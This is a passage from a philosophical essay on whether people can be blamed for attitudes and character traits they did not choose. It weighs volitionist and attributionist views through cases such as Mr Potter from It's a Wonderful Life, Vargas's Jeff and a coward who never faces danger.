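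They therefore need to find something in resentment that a low opinion lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts on which resentment consists partly of thoughts about its target and is fitting only if those thoughts are true. Peter Graham thinks the thought is that the person has violated a moral requirement of respect. Jada Strabbing thinks resentment also includes the thought that the person could have acted with a better will. Rosen adds a "retributive thought", that the person deserves to suffer for what she did.

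If Rosen or Strabbing is right, resenting someone who could not have done better may be a mistake even if it does her no harm. On Graham's view, the resentment could be accurate, provided that respect requires certain attitudes as well as certain acts. So the burden premise is plausible for open reproach and punishment, but for private resentment the argument depends on what resentment is.

### What a person can avoid

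The fairness premise is most convincing when the burden is something like a fine. Gary Watson, whose 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" shaped this part of the debate, accepts that people can have an indirect opportunity to avoid such a burden. As Levy explains Watson's view, a doctor who lacks the skill to treat patients safely may have no excuse if she knew what the job required and could have turned it down.

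Some burdens are not unfair even when the person who bears them could not have avoided them. A choir that turns away a man with a poor voice burdens him for something he can't help, but he has no complaint if the choir has judged his voice correctly. His friends also burden him if they stop confiding in him because he despises them, and it doesn't seem to matter whether he chose to despise them. Resentment may be more like these responses than like a fine. Scanlon draws a similar distinction, since he thinks that avoidability affects which sanctions are fair but not whether a person is responsible.

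The avoidability premise overlooks how attitudes respond to reasons. Sebastian Schmidt's *Blameworthiness for Non-Culpable Attitudes* (2024) tests it with a case adapted from Angela Smith. Abigail grew up in a racist community and absorbed its views. Later, in a library, she reads something that ought to change her mind, but it doesn't. She might give up her racist beliefs if she read further, but the library is on fire and she ought to leave. Since Abigail has done everything she should, volitionists must say she is not blameworthy for still holding these beliefs. Schmidt thinks she can be blameworthy, because she already had sufficient reason to give them up. He would not blame her for beliefs that all her earlier reasons supported, so he is more lenient than Harman is towards the Mafia man. His later book, *Responsibility for Rationality*, argues more generally that being irrational can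 warrant moral blame.

In one sense, Abigail had an opportunity to avoid her beliefs, because she had the evidence and, presumably, the ability to respond to it. But she could not have used that ability by deciding to, just as Jill could not have decided to remember the allergy. The volitionist will say that this kind of opportunity is not enough. The fairness argument then depends on the view of control that critics of the act principle reject, so it can't be an independent reason to accept that view.

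### Bad people and blameworthy people

Levy argues in his 2005 paper that attributionists have explained who is a bad person but not who is blameworthy. He agrees that a man who consistently ignores other people's suffering is callous, and that this is a moral flaw, but he thinks it does not follow that the man is to blame for it. Levy thinks attributionists have to show that having such a flaw is enough to make someone blameworthy for it, since they themselves accept that it is not enough when someone's faults result from a temporary mental illness.

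Levy's main example is Phineas Gage, a sober and hardworking man who became dissolute and antisocial after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. Scanlon thinks we can't attribute attitudes to a person if they come from a temporary change of character, but that we can if the change is permanent and the person accepts it. On this view, Gage became responsible for his new ways once it was clear they would last. Levy finds it more plausible that Gage was disagreeable but not blameworthy.

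The difficulty is sharper in a variation where a neuroscientist makes a man cruel by removing some of his brain tissue, which she keeps in her fridge. On Scanlon's test, if she puts the tissue back soon afterwards, the man was not to blame for his cruelty, because the change was temporary. If the fridge breaks down and she can't put it back, he was to blame all along. This is a serious problem for the test, because whether someone is to blame today shouldn't depend on what happens to a fridge tomorrow. But an attributionist can drop the test and ask instead how well the cruelty fits with the man's other attitudes now.

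Levy also attacks the idea that we are responsible for our attitudes because they are in principle under the control of reason. A driver whose steering wheel has come off has no control over her car, even though cars are controllable in principle. And if we discovered that most intelligent species in the galaxy can change their height by changing their judgements, humans would not become responsible for their own height. These comparisons count against anyone who thinks we are responsible for something just because things of that kind can be controlled. They count less against Smith, who asks whether a particular attitude reflects the judgement of the person who has it. The driver's swerve reflects no judgement of hers, and neither does anyone's height, but a racist's contempt usually reflects what he thinks.

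Smith accepts that some creatures are bad without being blameworthy. A vicious dog is one, because its attack doesn't express any view about what its victim is owed. But she thinks we should hardly ever say this of an adult who can reason. In her view, if we call his judgements bad but deny that he is responsible for them, we treat him as someone to be managed rather than reasoned with. She discusses Robert Harris, who murdered two young men and had suffered horrific abuse as a child. Smith distinguishes whether Harris was responsible for *becoming* cruel from whether he was responsible for the cruel judgements he then made. She accepts that a terrible childhood can make the appropriate criticism less serious, but denies that it removes responsibility.

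The separation is useful, but the charge of disrespect is less convincing. A teacher can reason with a pupil about a mistake without blaming him for it, so Levy can treat Harris as someone who has reasons and still think that blame is out of place. Smith also cites Harris's refusal to make excuses. According to his sister, he said that "he had his chance" and "took the road to hell". But Harris was then claiming that he had a choice, which volitionists think blame requires.

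### Contempt from someone who could not have seen better

In *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, Talbert (2013) answers the fairness argument more directly. His main example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping George's firm will collapse and the authorities will prosecute George for fraud. Suppose Potter sincerely thinks this is permissible. FitzPatrick, who introduced the example into the debate, argues that Potter could reasonably have been expected to examine his values. Levy replies that nothing Potter cares about gives him a reason to examine them, and that it is unfair to blame people for what they could have avoided only by chance or through some malfunction.

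Talbert agrees with Levy that we can't reasonably expect Potter to see better, but still thinks George's resentment is appropriate. Potter knows he is ruining George and takes this as a reason to go ahead. His conduct expresses the judgement that George's welfare doesn't matter, and George is entitled to object to that judgement however Potter came to make it.

Talbert says the same of Bill, Rosen's example of a man who lies to his wife because a bad upbringing has convinced him that his interests outweigh his moral reasons not to lie. Rosen thinks Bill's wife should conclude "Poor Bill" and excuse him. Talbert points out that she is hurt because she has learned how little her interests matter to her husband.

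Talbert thinks Potter can be blamed even though he could not have rationally chosen otherwise. Talbert argues that unavoidability usually excuses because it prevents an act from expressing the agent's judgement, as when someone acts under a compulsion. Potter is under no compulsion and does exactly what he thinks best, and he would have acted differently if he had seen a good enough reason to. Telling Potter that he ought to have treated George better would be useless as advice, but Talbert thinks blame is often a protest, and a protest can be justified even when it has no chance of persuading anyone.

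In Levy's own test case, plants can suffer and people who tread on them do harm without knowing it. We would not blame these people. Smith and Talbert both accept this verdict but point out that the ignorance is factual. Someone who doesn't know that a plant can suffer has not dismissed its suffering, so the example gives no reason to excuse Potter. A better comparison with Potter would be a person who knows that the plant is in severe pain and thinks its pain doesn't count, and Talbert would blame him.

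Levy's point about psychopaths is harder to answer. He argues that someone who can't grasp a moral demand can't flout it, and so can't challenge anyone's moral standing any more than a tsunami can. The comparison goes too far, since a psychopath may know that he is causing pain. But contempt seems to involve denying someone's importance, and it is doubtful that a person who has never understood that kind of importance can deny it. Potter clearly can, because he understands what George would say and thinks it is worthless.

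Talbert's examples all involve people who act. A defender of the act principle who isn't a volitionist could therefore accept his verdicts, blaming Potter for keeping the money and treating his contempt as the ground of blame. But she could no longer use the fairness argument to rule out direct blame for the contempt itself. If George may resent Potter for an act that Potter had no rational way of avoiding, then Potter's inability to avoid his contempt doesn't by itself make it unfair to resent him for that too.

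### Two kinds of responsibility, or three

Perhaps Levy and Smith are talking about different kinds of responsibility. Watson distinguished two. An act is *attributable* to a person if it expresses her values, and so shows something good or bad about her. A person is *accountable* for an act if others may demand better of her and treat her adversely when she fails to comply. Since adverse treatment has to be fair, accountability, unlike attributability, requires a reasonable opportunity to avoid it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) restates the contrast as one between being responsible and holding someone responsible.

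In *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, Luvisotto discusses Watson's example of a friend who betrays her ideals by taking a dull but secure job. We may think her choice was cowardly, but in many such cases the choice is nobody else's business, and she owes nobody an apology. Luvisotto argues that Levy helped turn Watson's two kinds of responsibility into two rival theories of a single kind, and that philosophers then overlooked attributability as a practice of its own. On Watson's original scheme, Smith could be right about one kind and Levy about the other.

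Neither accepts this compromise. Smith argues that Watson's first kind of blame is unstable. Watson considers a man who says he doesn't believe in moral responsibility but calls the theft of his books "shoddy". If the man is only grading the thief, as he might grade a badly made chair, his judgment is too shallow to be blame. If he is condemning the thief, he is already making the kind of criticism that Watson reserves for accountability. Smith thinks Watson confuses whether someone is open to moral criticism with whether anyone should voice that criticism or act on it. Her argument works against some of Watson's descriptions, but we criticise the values of the friend with the dull job without thinking that she has wronged anybody.

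In a 2011 paper, Shoemaker proposed three kinds of responsibility. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for others. Each has its own pair of sentiments, and someone can be responsible in one way but not another. The mother who goes on caring about her murderous son illustrates attributability without answerability, and George's anniversary carnations are meant to illustrate answerability without accountability. Shoemaker's scheme gives volitionists less support than they might hope for, because even accountability is a response to a person's regard for others. People don't usually choose this quality of will, and it may be as involuntary as their beliefs.

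### Five responses to an attitude nobody chose

We can test whether the dispute is about words by asking which responses to a person are appropriate, instead of whether she is "responsible". Suppose a man despises his sister-in-law, though he never chose to and there was nothing he should have done to prevent it. The table shows what Levy's and Smith's views imply about him.

| Response | Levy | Smith |
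|---|---|---|
| A lower opinion of him | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| A demand for his reasons | Appropriate, as a request to change | Appropriate, because he is already responsible |
| Resentment | Not appropriate | Appropriate |
| Guilt on his part | Left open | Appropriate, as self-reproach |
| A sanction | A further question | A further question |

They agree that his sister-in-law may think less of him, and both separate responsibility from the question of sanctions. They disagree about the demand for reasons partly because they disagree about its purpose, which Levy thinks is forward-looking. Just as we can ask someone to fix a problem he caused by accident without blaming him for it, we can ask the man to reconsider his contempt. Once he sees that it is unjustified, he may gain some control over it and become responsible for it from then on. This explains why his sister-in-law might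 say "Think again", but not why she might ask "How could you have thought that of me?" after he has changed his mind.

Guilt is a less useful test. Adams's ungrateful man reproaches himself, but Levy notes that, according to Bernard Williams, it can be rational to feel this way about something one isn't responsible for. So the man's guilt may not show that others could rightly blame him.

The remaining disagreement, over resentment, is about more than words. Levy says that the sister-in-law should not resent the man, and Smith says that she may. They could still have different emotions in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hieronymi and Talbert suggest that there are two kinds of resentment, a simple one that represents someone as having shown ill will and a more complex one that includes a further thought, such as that he could have done better. The simple kind could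 fit the man's contempt, but the complex kind might not. *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits* similarly distinguishes ordinary blame from a detached kind, and says that only the detached kind is appropriate for people raised without any glimpse of true morality.

In *It's (almost) all about desert*, Rudy, writing as Rudy-Hiller, traces the deepest disagreements about responsibility to the role that deserved harm should play in the theory. That diagnosis fits this dispute well. If blaming the man means thinking that he deserves to suffer, the fairness argument is powerful, because it is hard to believe that anyone deserves to suffer for an attitude he could do nothing about. The argument is much weaker if blaming him means taking his contempt as an offence and holding it against him. The two sides would then still disagree about which of these responses should be called "blame",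 but that part of the dispute would be verbal.

Zimmerman (2016), in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, denies that responsibility is essentially interpersonal and that it consists in answerability. On his view, even if we may ask the man for his reasons, it doesn't follow that he is responsible for his contempt.

### Apology and forgiveness

People often apologise for things they did not choose, but Levy argues that this need not mean they accept blame, because an apology can also deny responsibility. Someone who treads on a stranger's foot on a crowded subway says "Sorry, I lost my balance" to make clear that he meant no harm. Levy thinks Smith's apology for forgetting her friend's birthday was of this kind, because she also explained how busy she had been, and people who fully accept blame don't usually offer excuses.

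Schmidt distinguishes the two kinds of apology by how the other person can respond. If someone apologises for an accident that wasn't his fault, there is nothing to forgive, so it makes no sense to refuse him forgiveness. Schmidt thinks this is true even of Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own. The parents may be too distraught to say so, but he does not need their forgiveness. When an apology admits blame, however, the injured person can intelligibly forgive, refuse or ask for more time.

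In one of Schmidt's cases, Carla and Jack visit their daughter, notice the state of her garden and want to give her a lesson in gardening. They manage not to, but she notices the desire and it spoils the visit. In another, Ramona, an irascible manager, gets angry with a subordinate who has done nothing wrong, and is very unfriendly to him. Schmidt stipulates that there was nothing these people should have done earlier to avoid their attitudes, and that they could not reasonably have controlled their behaviour better. He thinks that they should still apologise, and that the daughter and the subordinate could intelligibly refuse to forgive them. If so, Carla, Jack and Ramona are to blame for something. Since they did all that anyone could reasonably ask of them, he concludes that the blame begins with the attitude.

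This is a better argument than an appeal to apology alone, but it is weaker in Ramona's case than in the parents'. As Schmidt recognises, Ramona would presumably apologise for how she treated her subordinate. Someone who shares Clarke's view could blame her directly for that treatment and take her anger as the ground for the blame. Carla and Jack did almost nothing, and their daughter objects to their wish to correct her. A volitionist could say that the daughter is entitled to keep her distance from them but has nothing to forgive.

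Schmidt accepts that volitionists could instead recommend changing our practice of apology and forgiveness. Rosen and Zimmerman could easily accept this recommendation, since they already think that many of our ordinary judgements of blame are unjustified. It is harder to accept for anyone who defends the act principle as a description of how we already blame one another.

Readers may also find Schmidt's stipulations hard to accept, as many participants found Theisen and Andow's. They may doubt that Ramona never had a reasonable opportunity to work on her temper. If they would refuse to forgive her, it may be because they imagine years of earlier outbursts that she did nothing about.

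## Blame for vicious character

Ramona's anger lasts for an afternoon, but she is still irascible on days when nobody annoys her. Irascibility is a vice, a lasting disposition to act, think or feel badly. Three claims about vices are easy to confuse:

- People are to blame for having them.
- People are to blame for some of their acts because those acts show a vice.
- People are morally worse for having them, whether or not they are to blame for anything.

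The act principle rules out only direct blame for having a vice. Ramona's subordinate may judge her unfriendliness more harshly once he learns that she treats every junior this way. But he still blames her for how she treated him, and her irascibility is only the ground of the blame. He can also think she is a worse person than her even-tempered colleagues without blaming her for it. The blog post *Moral Luck* (2009) separates blame from badness with the example of someone who would have killed a pedestrian if circumstances had been slightly different. He is no better than a person who did kill one, but there is less to blame him for.

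These claims make it easier to understand why Zimmerman is willing to call someone blameworthy merely for having an objectionable trait. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained in 2017 that his original argument concerned only the form of blameworthiness that supposedly justifies punishment. A person could then be blameworthy for a vice in some other sense, though Levy would probably say that being blameworthy in that sense is just being bad.

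### How people come to have a character

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people praise and blame what is voluntary, and pardon or sometimes pity what is involuntary. He therefore has to explain how a vice can be voluntary, since an unjust man can't become just by wishing to. In Book III, chapter 5, he argues that the man made himself unjust.

1. When it is up to us to do something, it is also up to us not to do it.
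2. We acquire a character by acting. People become unjust by cheating, and self-indulgent by spending their time drinking.
3. Only someone quite senseless could fail to know that repeated acts have this effect.
4. So a man who keeps cheating becomes unjust voluntarily.

Aristotle compares the unjust man to someone who has ruined his health by ignoring his doctors. He could once have stayed well, but he can't recover at will, just as someone who has thrown a stone can't take it back. Aristotle holds that we control our acts throughout, but only the beginning of a state of character. He says that anyone would blame a man who went blind through drink, though nobody blames a man born blind.

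On this account, responsibility for a vice is derivative, as the act principle requires, but it does not require knowing wrongdoing. The young cheat is responsible for his vice only if he knew that cheating would make him a cheat. A volitionist would also require him to have believed that he ought not to cheat.

Aristotle considers the objection that a careless man may just be the kind of man who doesn't take care. He replies that the man became like this by living slackly. But there must also be some explanation of why he lived slackly, and Aristotle stresses how much depends on the habits people form in childhood. He claims only that we are in some way partly the causes of our characters, which is modest enough to be plausible. A woman who had a brutal upbringing and then indulged her cruelty for thirty years has contributed to her own character, though it would be hard to say how much.

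### Jeff at fifteen

Ruining one's character is like ruining one's health only if one can see what one is doing. Vargas argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often can't. One of his cases, which Timpe quotes in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, is about Jeff, a rude, inconsiderate and unreflective middle-aged manager. When people react badly to him, he blames their shortcomings. His superiors tell him to lay off a group of long-serving employees, and he does it very insensitively.

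When Jeff was 15, he concluded that only jerks had success with girls, so he decided to become one. He hesitated because he feared his friends would laugh at him and the girls would find out. Becoming a jerk took him less than a school year. His parents thought he was being a typical teenager and ignored his rudeness, and he became very popular with girls, though this may have been due to a growth spurt. He would have given up the plan if he had gone to a school on the other side of town. It never occurred to him that he would one day lay people off cruelly, and Vargas stipulates that a boy of his age and background could not reasonably have foreseen it.

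Most people would probably still hold Jeff responsible for how he treated the employees. If he can no longer help being a jerk, we have to trace his responsibility back to the decision he made at 15. But people are usually responsible for a result only if they could reasonably have foreseen it. Vargas concludes that we have to give up tracing, revise the foresight condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

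In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) reply that whether he could foresee the result depends on how we describe it. No 15-year-old could foresee that he would fire those particular people on that day, but he could foresee that being a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. They think this is enough for responsibility, just as someone who gets drunk need not foresee exactly what he will do. They also doubt that tracing is necessary, because we normally assume that even a confirmed jerk can act against his character.

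Vargas anticipated the reply about descriptions and suggested changing the story so that Jeff thinks he is becoming "cool" and can't see what is bad about it. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected that he would treat people poorly. This answer is less convincing, because everything Jeff noticed and cared about indicated that the plan was working, and the adults who might have corrected him did not.

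Timpe instead revises the condition about foresight so that ignorance does not excuse a person who would have acted the same way without it. He takes this idea from Aquinas, who describes a hunter who shoots at what he thinks is a deer and kills an enemy he already wanted dead. Timpe argues that Jeff's ignorance does not excuse him if he would have become a jerk even knowing where it would lead. If that knowledge would have stopped him, Timpe still holds him responsible, because a 15-year-old knows that it is wrong to degrade people and has reason to believe that a jerk might do so.

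The argument about the version of Jeff who would have stopped if he had known does not work for a boy who thinks he is becoming cool. Aquinas's hunter is also a doubtful model for the version of Jeff who would have gone ahead anyway. The hunter is wicked to want his enemy dead, but it is not obvious that he is to blame for this death as well as for the wish.

Even if Jeff could have foreseen enough, his decision at 15 can't support much blame. His doubts were about embarrassment, not about whether it was wrong to become a jerk, so volitionists would not count it as knowing wrongdoing. It was also a silly adolescent plan, and someone who thinks badly of Jeff the manager is hardly thinking of it. If Jeff deserves serious blame for being a jerk, it is more likely for the decades that followed, when he saw people recoil from him and always decided it was their fault.

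### Hume and Reid on what acts reveal

David Hume would have thought Jeff's adolescence irrelevant. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that acts are "temporary and perishing", so if nothing lasting in a person caused an act, nothing remains in him to blame once it is over. We blame acts only as signs of some quality or character. Hume thinks this explains why we blame people less for what they do in haste, and why repentance clears a person who also reforms, since his old acts were evidence of a bad character he no longer has.

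Aristotle blames people for their characters because their own acts formed them. Hume instead bases blame for an act on the character that produced it, and it doesn't matter to him how the person acquired that character. He would therefore reject the act principle, although his word for the response is usually closer to "disapproval" than to "resentment".

Hume's argument from the shortness of acts is weak. Making a loan takes a moment, but the debt remains until the borrower repays it. What Jeff did to his employees can also remain a reason to blame him after he has finished speaking, because he is still the man who did it. An employee would still have a complaint against Jeff after hearing that he had become considerate, though she might be readier to forgive him.

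Acts out of character are also a problem for Hume. Timpe describes a husband, normally attentive and truthful, who is in a hurry and tells his wife something he knows is false without thinking about whether it is wrong. We would not excuse the lie just because he is usually truthful. Hume could say that the lie reveals some slight but lasting carelessness about the truth. But if every act reveals some disposition, his claim that we blame people only for what shows their character no longer excludes anything.

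A case of Holly Smith's gives Hume some support. Clara dislikes another woman and would like to hurt her, but concern for her own reputation has always stopped her. A psychology teacher removes this concern by hypnosis, and Clara makes a cutting attack on the woman's appearance. According to the encyclopedia, Smith thinks Clara is not to blame because the attack shows only one bad desire and not enough of her moral personality. Many people would agree that she is not to blame, but their reason may be that she was hypnotised, not that the attack revealed too little about her.

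Thomas Reid, a critic of Hume, thought moral judgment applies first to acts. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he holds that nothing can be virtuous or immoral unless the will is concerned in it. An ancient author had said that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replies that, taken literally, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. Reid can still call a man just while he sleeps, because Reid thinks of justice as a fixed purpose, and a purpose belongs to the will.

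Reid also limits what people are responsible for after they damage themselves. He imagines a sailor who cuts off his own fingers to escape service. The sailor is guilty of a great crime, but once he has been punished for it, ordering him up the mast and punishing him again for disobeying would be cruel. If Jeff can't behave better now, Reid's reasoning implies that Jeff is to blame for making himself a jerk but not for each cruelty that follows. This is close to Holly Smith's view of the student who ignored the first-aid class. Aristotle's comparison with a stone-thrower suggests the opposite, since we hold the thrower responsible for the window the stone breaks.

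A defender of the act principle can agree with Hume that blame is grounded in what an act reveals, and with Reid that the object of blame must involve the will.

### Mr Potter's arrogance

FitzPatrick considers character as well as blame for acts. In his example, Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who sees nothing wrong with ruining poor families, learned his values from an equally ruthless father. But he has since had a good general education, and he has lived for years in the same town as George Bailey and his father, Peter, who think and act very differently. He dismisses their views as "socialist" or "liberal" without considering whether they might be right.

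FitzPatrick takes from Aquinas a distinction between two ways Potter might stay ignorant. Potter might avoid the truth in order to have an excuse, like the editor who did not want to hear about phone hacking. Aquinas calls this affected ignorance, and Rosen could agree that Potter is to blame for it. FitzPatrick is interested in the other possibility, that Potter fails to consider what he should because he is complacent, arrogant and self-indulgent. In that case Potter is quite sure he is right, so his failure is not akratic.

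FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame for this ignorance too. Neither his abilities nor his surroundings made it unreasonably difficult for him to learn better. He failed to learn because of what FitzPatrick calls "voluntary exercises of vices", such as arrogance, laziness, dogmatism and incuriosity. He could reasonably have been expected to stop exercising them and to take the opportunities he had.

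Potter exercises his vices through acts, such as dismissing an argument or choosing to spend his evenings at a club full of people who share his opinions and depend on the same investments. FitzPatrick holds that Potter is originally responsible for these choices and derivatively responsible for his moral ignorance and for what he does to the town. By indulging his vices, Potter also becomes responsible for their hardening. The account therefore keeps the act principle but drops the requirement that blame begin with knowing wrongdoing.

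FitzPatrick keeps a weaker knowledge requirement. Potter must know in general that beliefs need critical scrutiny, and his work shows that he does, since he would never base an investment on a forecast from a single firm with an interest in the answer. But he fails to apply the same standard to his moral opinions. If Potter did not know even this, FitzPatrick would look further into his past before blaming him. FitzPatrick also accepts that people may be blameless if they have undergone extreme indoctrination, if the relevant knowledge was not reasonably available in their society, or if the moral question is genuinely hard.

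Vice explains less of the culpability in this account than it appears to. FitzPatrick says that ignorance is culpable when it results from a *culpable* exercise of vice, so we still need to know what makes the exercise culpable. He answers that Potter's was culpable because Potter could reasonably have been expected to do better. Potter's arrogance mainly serves to rule out innocent explanations of his failure, such as depression or a lack of time.

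Levy and others also object that FitzPatrick treats two kinds of act differently without a good reason. On his view, Potter's ignorance prevents him from being originally responsible for ruining families but not for dismissing arguments. FitzPatrick answers that we can't understand why Potter is to blame for his business practices without mentioning what he should have done earlier, whereas we can understand why he is to blame for dismissing arguments without mentioning this. Clarke could reply that we don't need to consider Potter's earlier conduct in either case. If Potter was capable of seeing, when he signed the papers, that he was wronging these families, and could reasonably be expected to see it, he may be directly to blame for signing them.

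### Whether Potter has a reason to change

Levy replies that nothing Potter cares about gives him a reason to examine his values, because a person can reason only from what he already believes and wants. On this view, Potter could decide to listen to George Bailey only if his reasoning failed. Levy admits that Potter has epistemic vices but says, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Potter "does not conceive of them as vices", so he has no reason he could recognise to get rid of them.

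Chappell (2010), in *Expecting Better of the Ignorantly Unreasonable*, objects that Levy overlooks the obvious possibility that Potter could revise his beliefs. If those beliefs are unreasonable, Potter has evidence that ought to change them, and changing them in response would be an improvement in his reasoning, not a failure. Chappell thinks Levy confuses the idea that what is rational for Potter depends on the evidence he has with the idea that Potter is rational as long as he thinks he is.

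A reader of Chappell's post defended Levy by asking what it means to "have" evidence. If Potter can have evidence without recognising it as evidence, whether he acts on it may be partly a matter of luck. But as FitzPatrick's remark about investments shows, Potter already believes that people with an interest in the answer make unreliable advisers. He could infer from this that he should distrust his friends at the club, and that inference would be ordinary reasoning, not a malfunction.

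Levy can still say that the thought has to occur to Potter, and that Potter can't make it occur by deciding to. Clarke faces the same difficulty in the case of Ann, the inattentive driver. The difficulty is less serious in Potter's case because people have challenged him for years and each challenge was an occasion for the thought, so his failure is more like ignoring a prompt than forgetting something without one.

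Bergman (2024), in *Internalism and Culpable Irrationality*, argues that the claim that a person's rationality depends only on how things appear to her is incompatible with the claim that people are sometimes to blame for being irrational, although philosophers have usually thought the two go together. If Bergman is right, critics who blame Potter for his unreasonable dismissals can't share Levy's conception of rationality. Levy might prefer to give up the claim about blame, so this does not show that he is wrong.

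FitzPatrick answered Levy in a 2017 chapter of *Responsibility*, edited by Robichaud and Wieland. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, he argues that if we could not reasonably expect someone to avoid acting from an epistemic vice, the person's blame traces back to the vice and to the earlier acts that formed it. It must have been reasonable to expect the person to avoid those acts. The encyclopedia objects that volitionists would then ask whether the person saw that those acts were wrong.

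The answer also makes FitzPatrick depend on Aristotle's account of how people acquire their characters, which exposes him to Vargas's objection. Young Potter may have had no more idea than young Jeff of what he was turning himself into. FitzPatrick's original account was less vulnerable to this objection because FitzPatrick blamed Potter for what he did as an adult who had repeatedly been told he was wrong. The encyclopedia recommends that FitzPatrick instead adopt Montmarquet's view that we may expect people to be open to the truth whether or not they see the need for it.

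Volitionists may also be able to blame Potter more often than they think. *Tracing Culpable Ignorance* (Peels 2011) suggests that akrasia may not be so rare when people gather evidence or work on their intellectual virtues and vices. Potter may once have left a conversation with George suspecting that he ought to have listened, and then gone to his club to forget about it. If so, even Rosen could trace some of Potter's later ignorance to a knowing failure.

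### Vices that are hard to detect

In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Quassim Cassam defines an epistemic vice as a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically gets in the way of knowledge and is blameworthy "or otherwise reprehensible". The last phrase allows for vices that make someone a worse thinker and open to criticism, but not blameworthy.

Cassam also distinguishes responsibility for acquiring a vice from responsibility for failing to revise it. Someone who learned dogmatism from her parents may not be responsible for becoming dogmatic, but she may be to blame for remaining so if she could change. This fits Jeff and Potter better than Aristotle's account does, because it focuses on what they can do now rather than on their childhoods. A defender of the act principle can accept this distinction as long as the failure to change is an omission. But Cassam, drawing on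 Hieronymi, also allows that a person can control an attitude just by reconsidering what it is about, and such control need not involve an act.

Cassam calls vices stealthy when they make themselves hard to notice. An arrogant person, for example, is likely to dismiss anyone who tells him he is arrogant, whereas a careless person may discover her carelessness when she loses her keys again. Potter's vices are largely stealthy, which supports Levy's claim that he has trouble seeing any reason to change. But it would be strange if arrogance excused people more the more completely it kept them from noticing it. FitzPatrick can say that a stealthy vice reduces, but does not eliminate, what we may expect of someone.

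Heather Battaly separates having a vice from being responsible for acquiring it. Someone may have bad intellectual motives, such as caring more about being admired than about being right, even though she had no control over acquiring them. Battaly calls the view that such a person has a genuine vice "personalism", because the motives are part of who she is. She has also argued that philosophers who study epistemic vice need a conception of responsibility that does not depend entirely on voluntary control.

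Luvisotto (2021) develops a conception of this sort for beliefs. On this view, a person is responsible for a belief if it expresses how her values direct her sensitivity to reasons, and she is open to criticism if the belief expresses a vice. Luvisotto rejects the control requirement altogether, so we need not look for a choice in Potter's youth. But this is a theory of when criticism is appropriate, and Levy also thinks we may criticise bad people. The theory contradicts the act principle only if the criticism is blame.

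### A coward who never meets danger

Jeff and Potter show their vices every day. Suppose instead that a librarian in a quiet town would run out of a burning building without his children, but he never faces a fire, a robber or any other danger. Neither he nor anyone else suspects that he is a coward.

Hume's view implies that the librarian is as bad as if there had been a fire and he had run. According to Hume, virtue in rags is still virtue, and we love it even in a man confined to a dungeon, where it can have no effect. The same should be true of vice, so a fire would only give us evidence of what the librarian was already like. This is plausible as a judgement of how good a man he is, but it is much less plausible that his children already have something to forgive.

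Aristotle's account gives a different result. He thinks people become brave or cowardly by how they act in danger, and the librarian has never been in danger. If he became a coward through smaller evasions, such as letting a classmate take the blame for something he had done, he may be derivatively responsible for his cowardice. If he is just timid by nature, he is like the man born blind, whom Aristotle says no one would blame.

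It also matters what his cowardice consists of. He may be physically so prone to panic that he would run out of the building before he could think. He is no more to blame for this tendency than he would be for having hay fever. Or he may think his own safety is more important than his children's lives. Adams or Angela Smith could then blame him because he already has this bad attitude, even if it has never affected what he does. But they would be blaming him for the attitude, not for a disposition that has yet to show itself.

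The most typical coward loves his children and sincerely believes that he should save them from a fire, but his resolve would collapse when he felt the heat. Before the fire, there is nothing wrong with what he thinks, wants or values. He has a weakness but has never given in to it. It seems accurate to say that he is weaker than he appears but not yet to blame for anything, because he has not done what he would do in a fire and may never do it.

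This verdict does not extend to every vice. Cowardice and corruptibility can stay hidden for a lifetime because they show only when something prompts them, such as a fire or the offer of a bribe. Malice and arrogance seldom stay hidden from the person who has them, because they consist partly of what he thinks and feels. A malicious man on a desert island can still enjoy imagining his enemies' misfortunes. Malice is therefore a better example than cowardice for a critic of the act principle, but only because it involves more than a disposition.

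### Contempt

The act principle is in more trouble if people respond to vice with a kind of blame directed at character. Some philosophers think that contempt may be such a response. Michelle Mason (not the Mason who writes about moral ignorance) defends contempt in "Contempt as a Moral Attitude" (2003). Her example is Jean-Luc Godard's film *Contempt*, in which Camille comes to despise her screenwriter husband because he seems willing to use her to please a powerful producer. Camille does not want an apology for one evening, because she has changed her mind about what kind of man he is. Mason argues that contempt presents a person as ranking low by a standard that others may legitimately expect him to meet, and that it can be justified.

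In *Hard Feelings* (2013), Macalester Bell also describes contempt as a response to a whole person, whom we look down on and withdraw from. She thinks it is especially fitting towards arrogant people, hypocrites and racists, who claim a superiority they don't have. Resenting Potter would show him that he has wronged us, but holding him in contempt would also reject his high opinion of himself.

A common objection to contempt is that it reduces a person to one fault, although most people behave well in some situations and badly in others. Bell replies that how much a fault should count depends partly on our relationship with the person who has it. Camille's husband may be kind to strangers, but she cares most about whether he would use her to advance his career. The reply is reasonable for a wife or a friend, but less so for someone who despises a politician he has only read about.

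Contempt is awkward for volitionists who argue from fairness. They think it can be fair to hold a low opinion of someone but not to resent him, and contempt falls between the two. It seems to be a low opinion combined with coldness and withdrawal, and it can hurt more than resentment, because someone who resents us still expects something of us. If it is unfair to burden Potter with resentment, it is hard to see how it could be fair to burden him with contempt.

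They could forbid contempt as well, which would leave very little feeling in our judgements of character. Or they could say that contempt is fair because it is not blame. This has some plausibility, since people also feel contempt for stupidity and clumsiness, which hardly anyone considers blameworthy. But such contempt is usually unjustified, and one natural explanation is that people are not to blame for being stupid or clumsy.

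### Choice and character as foundations

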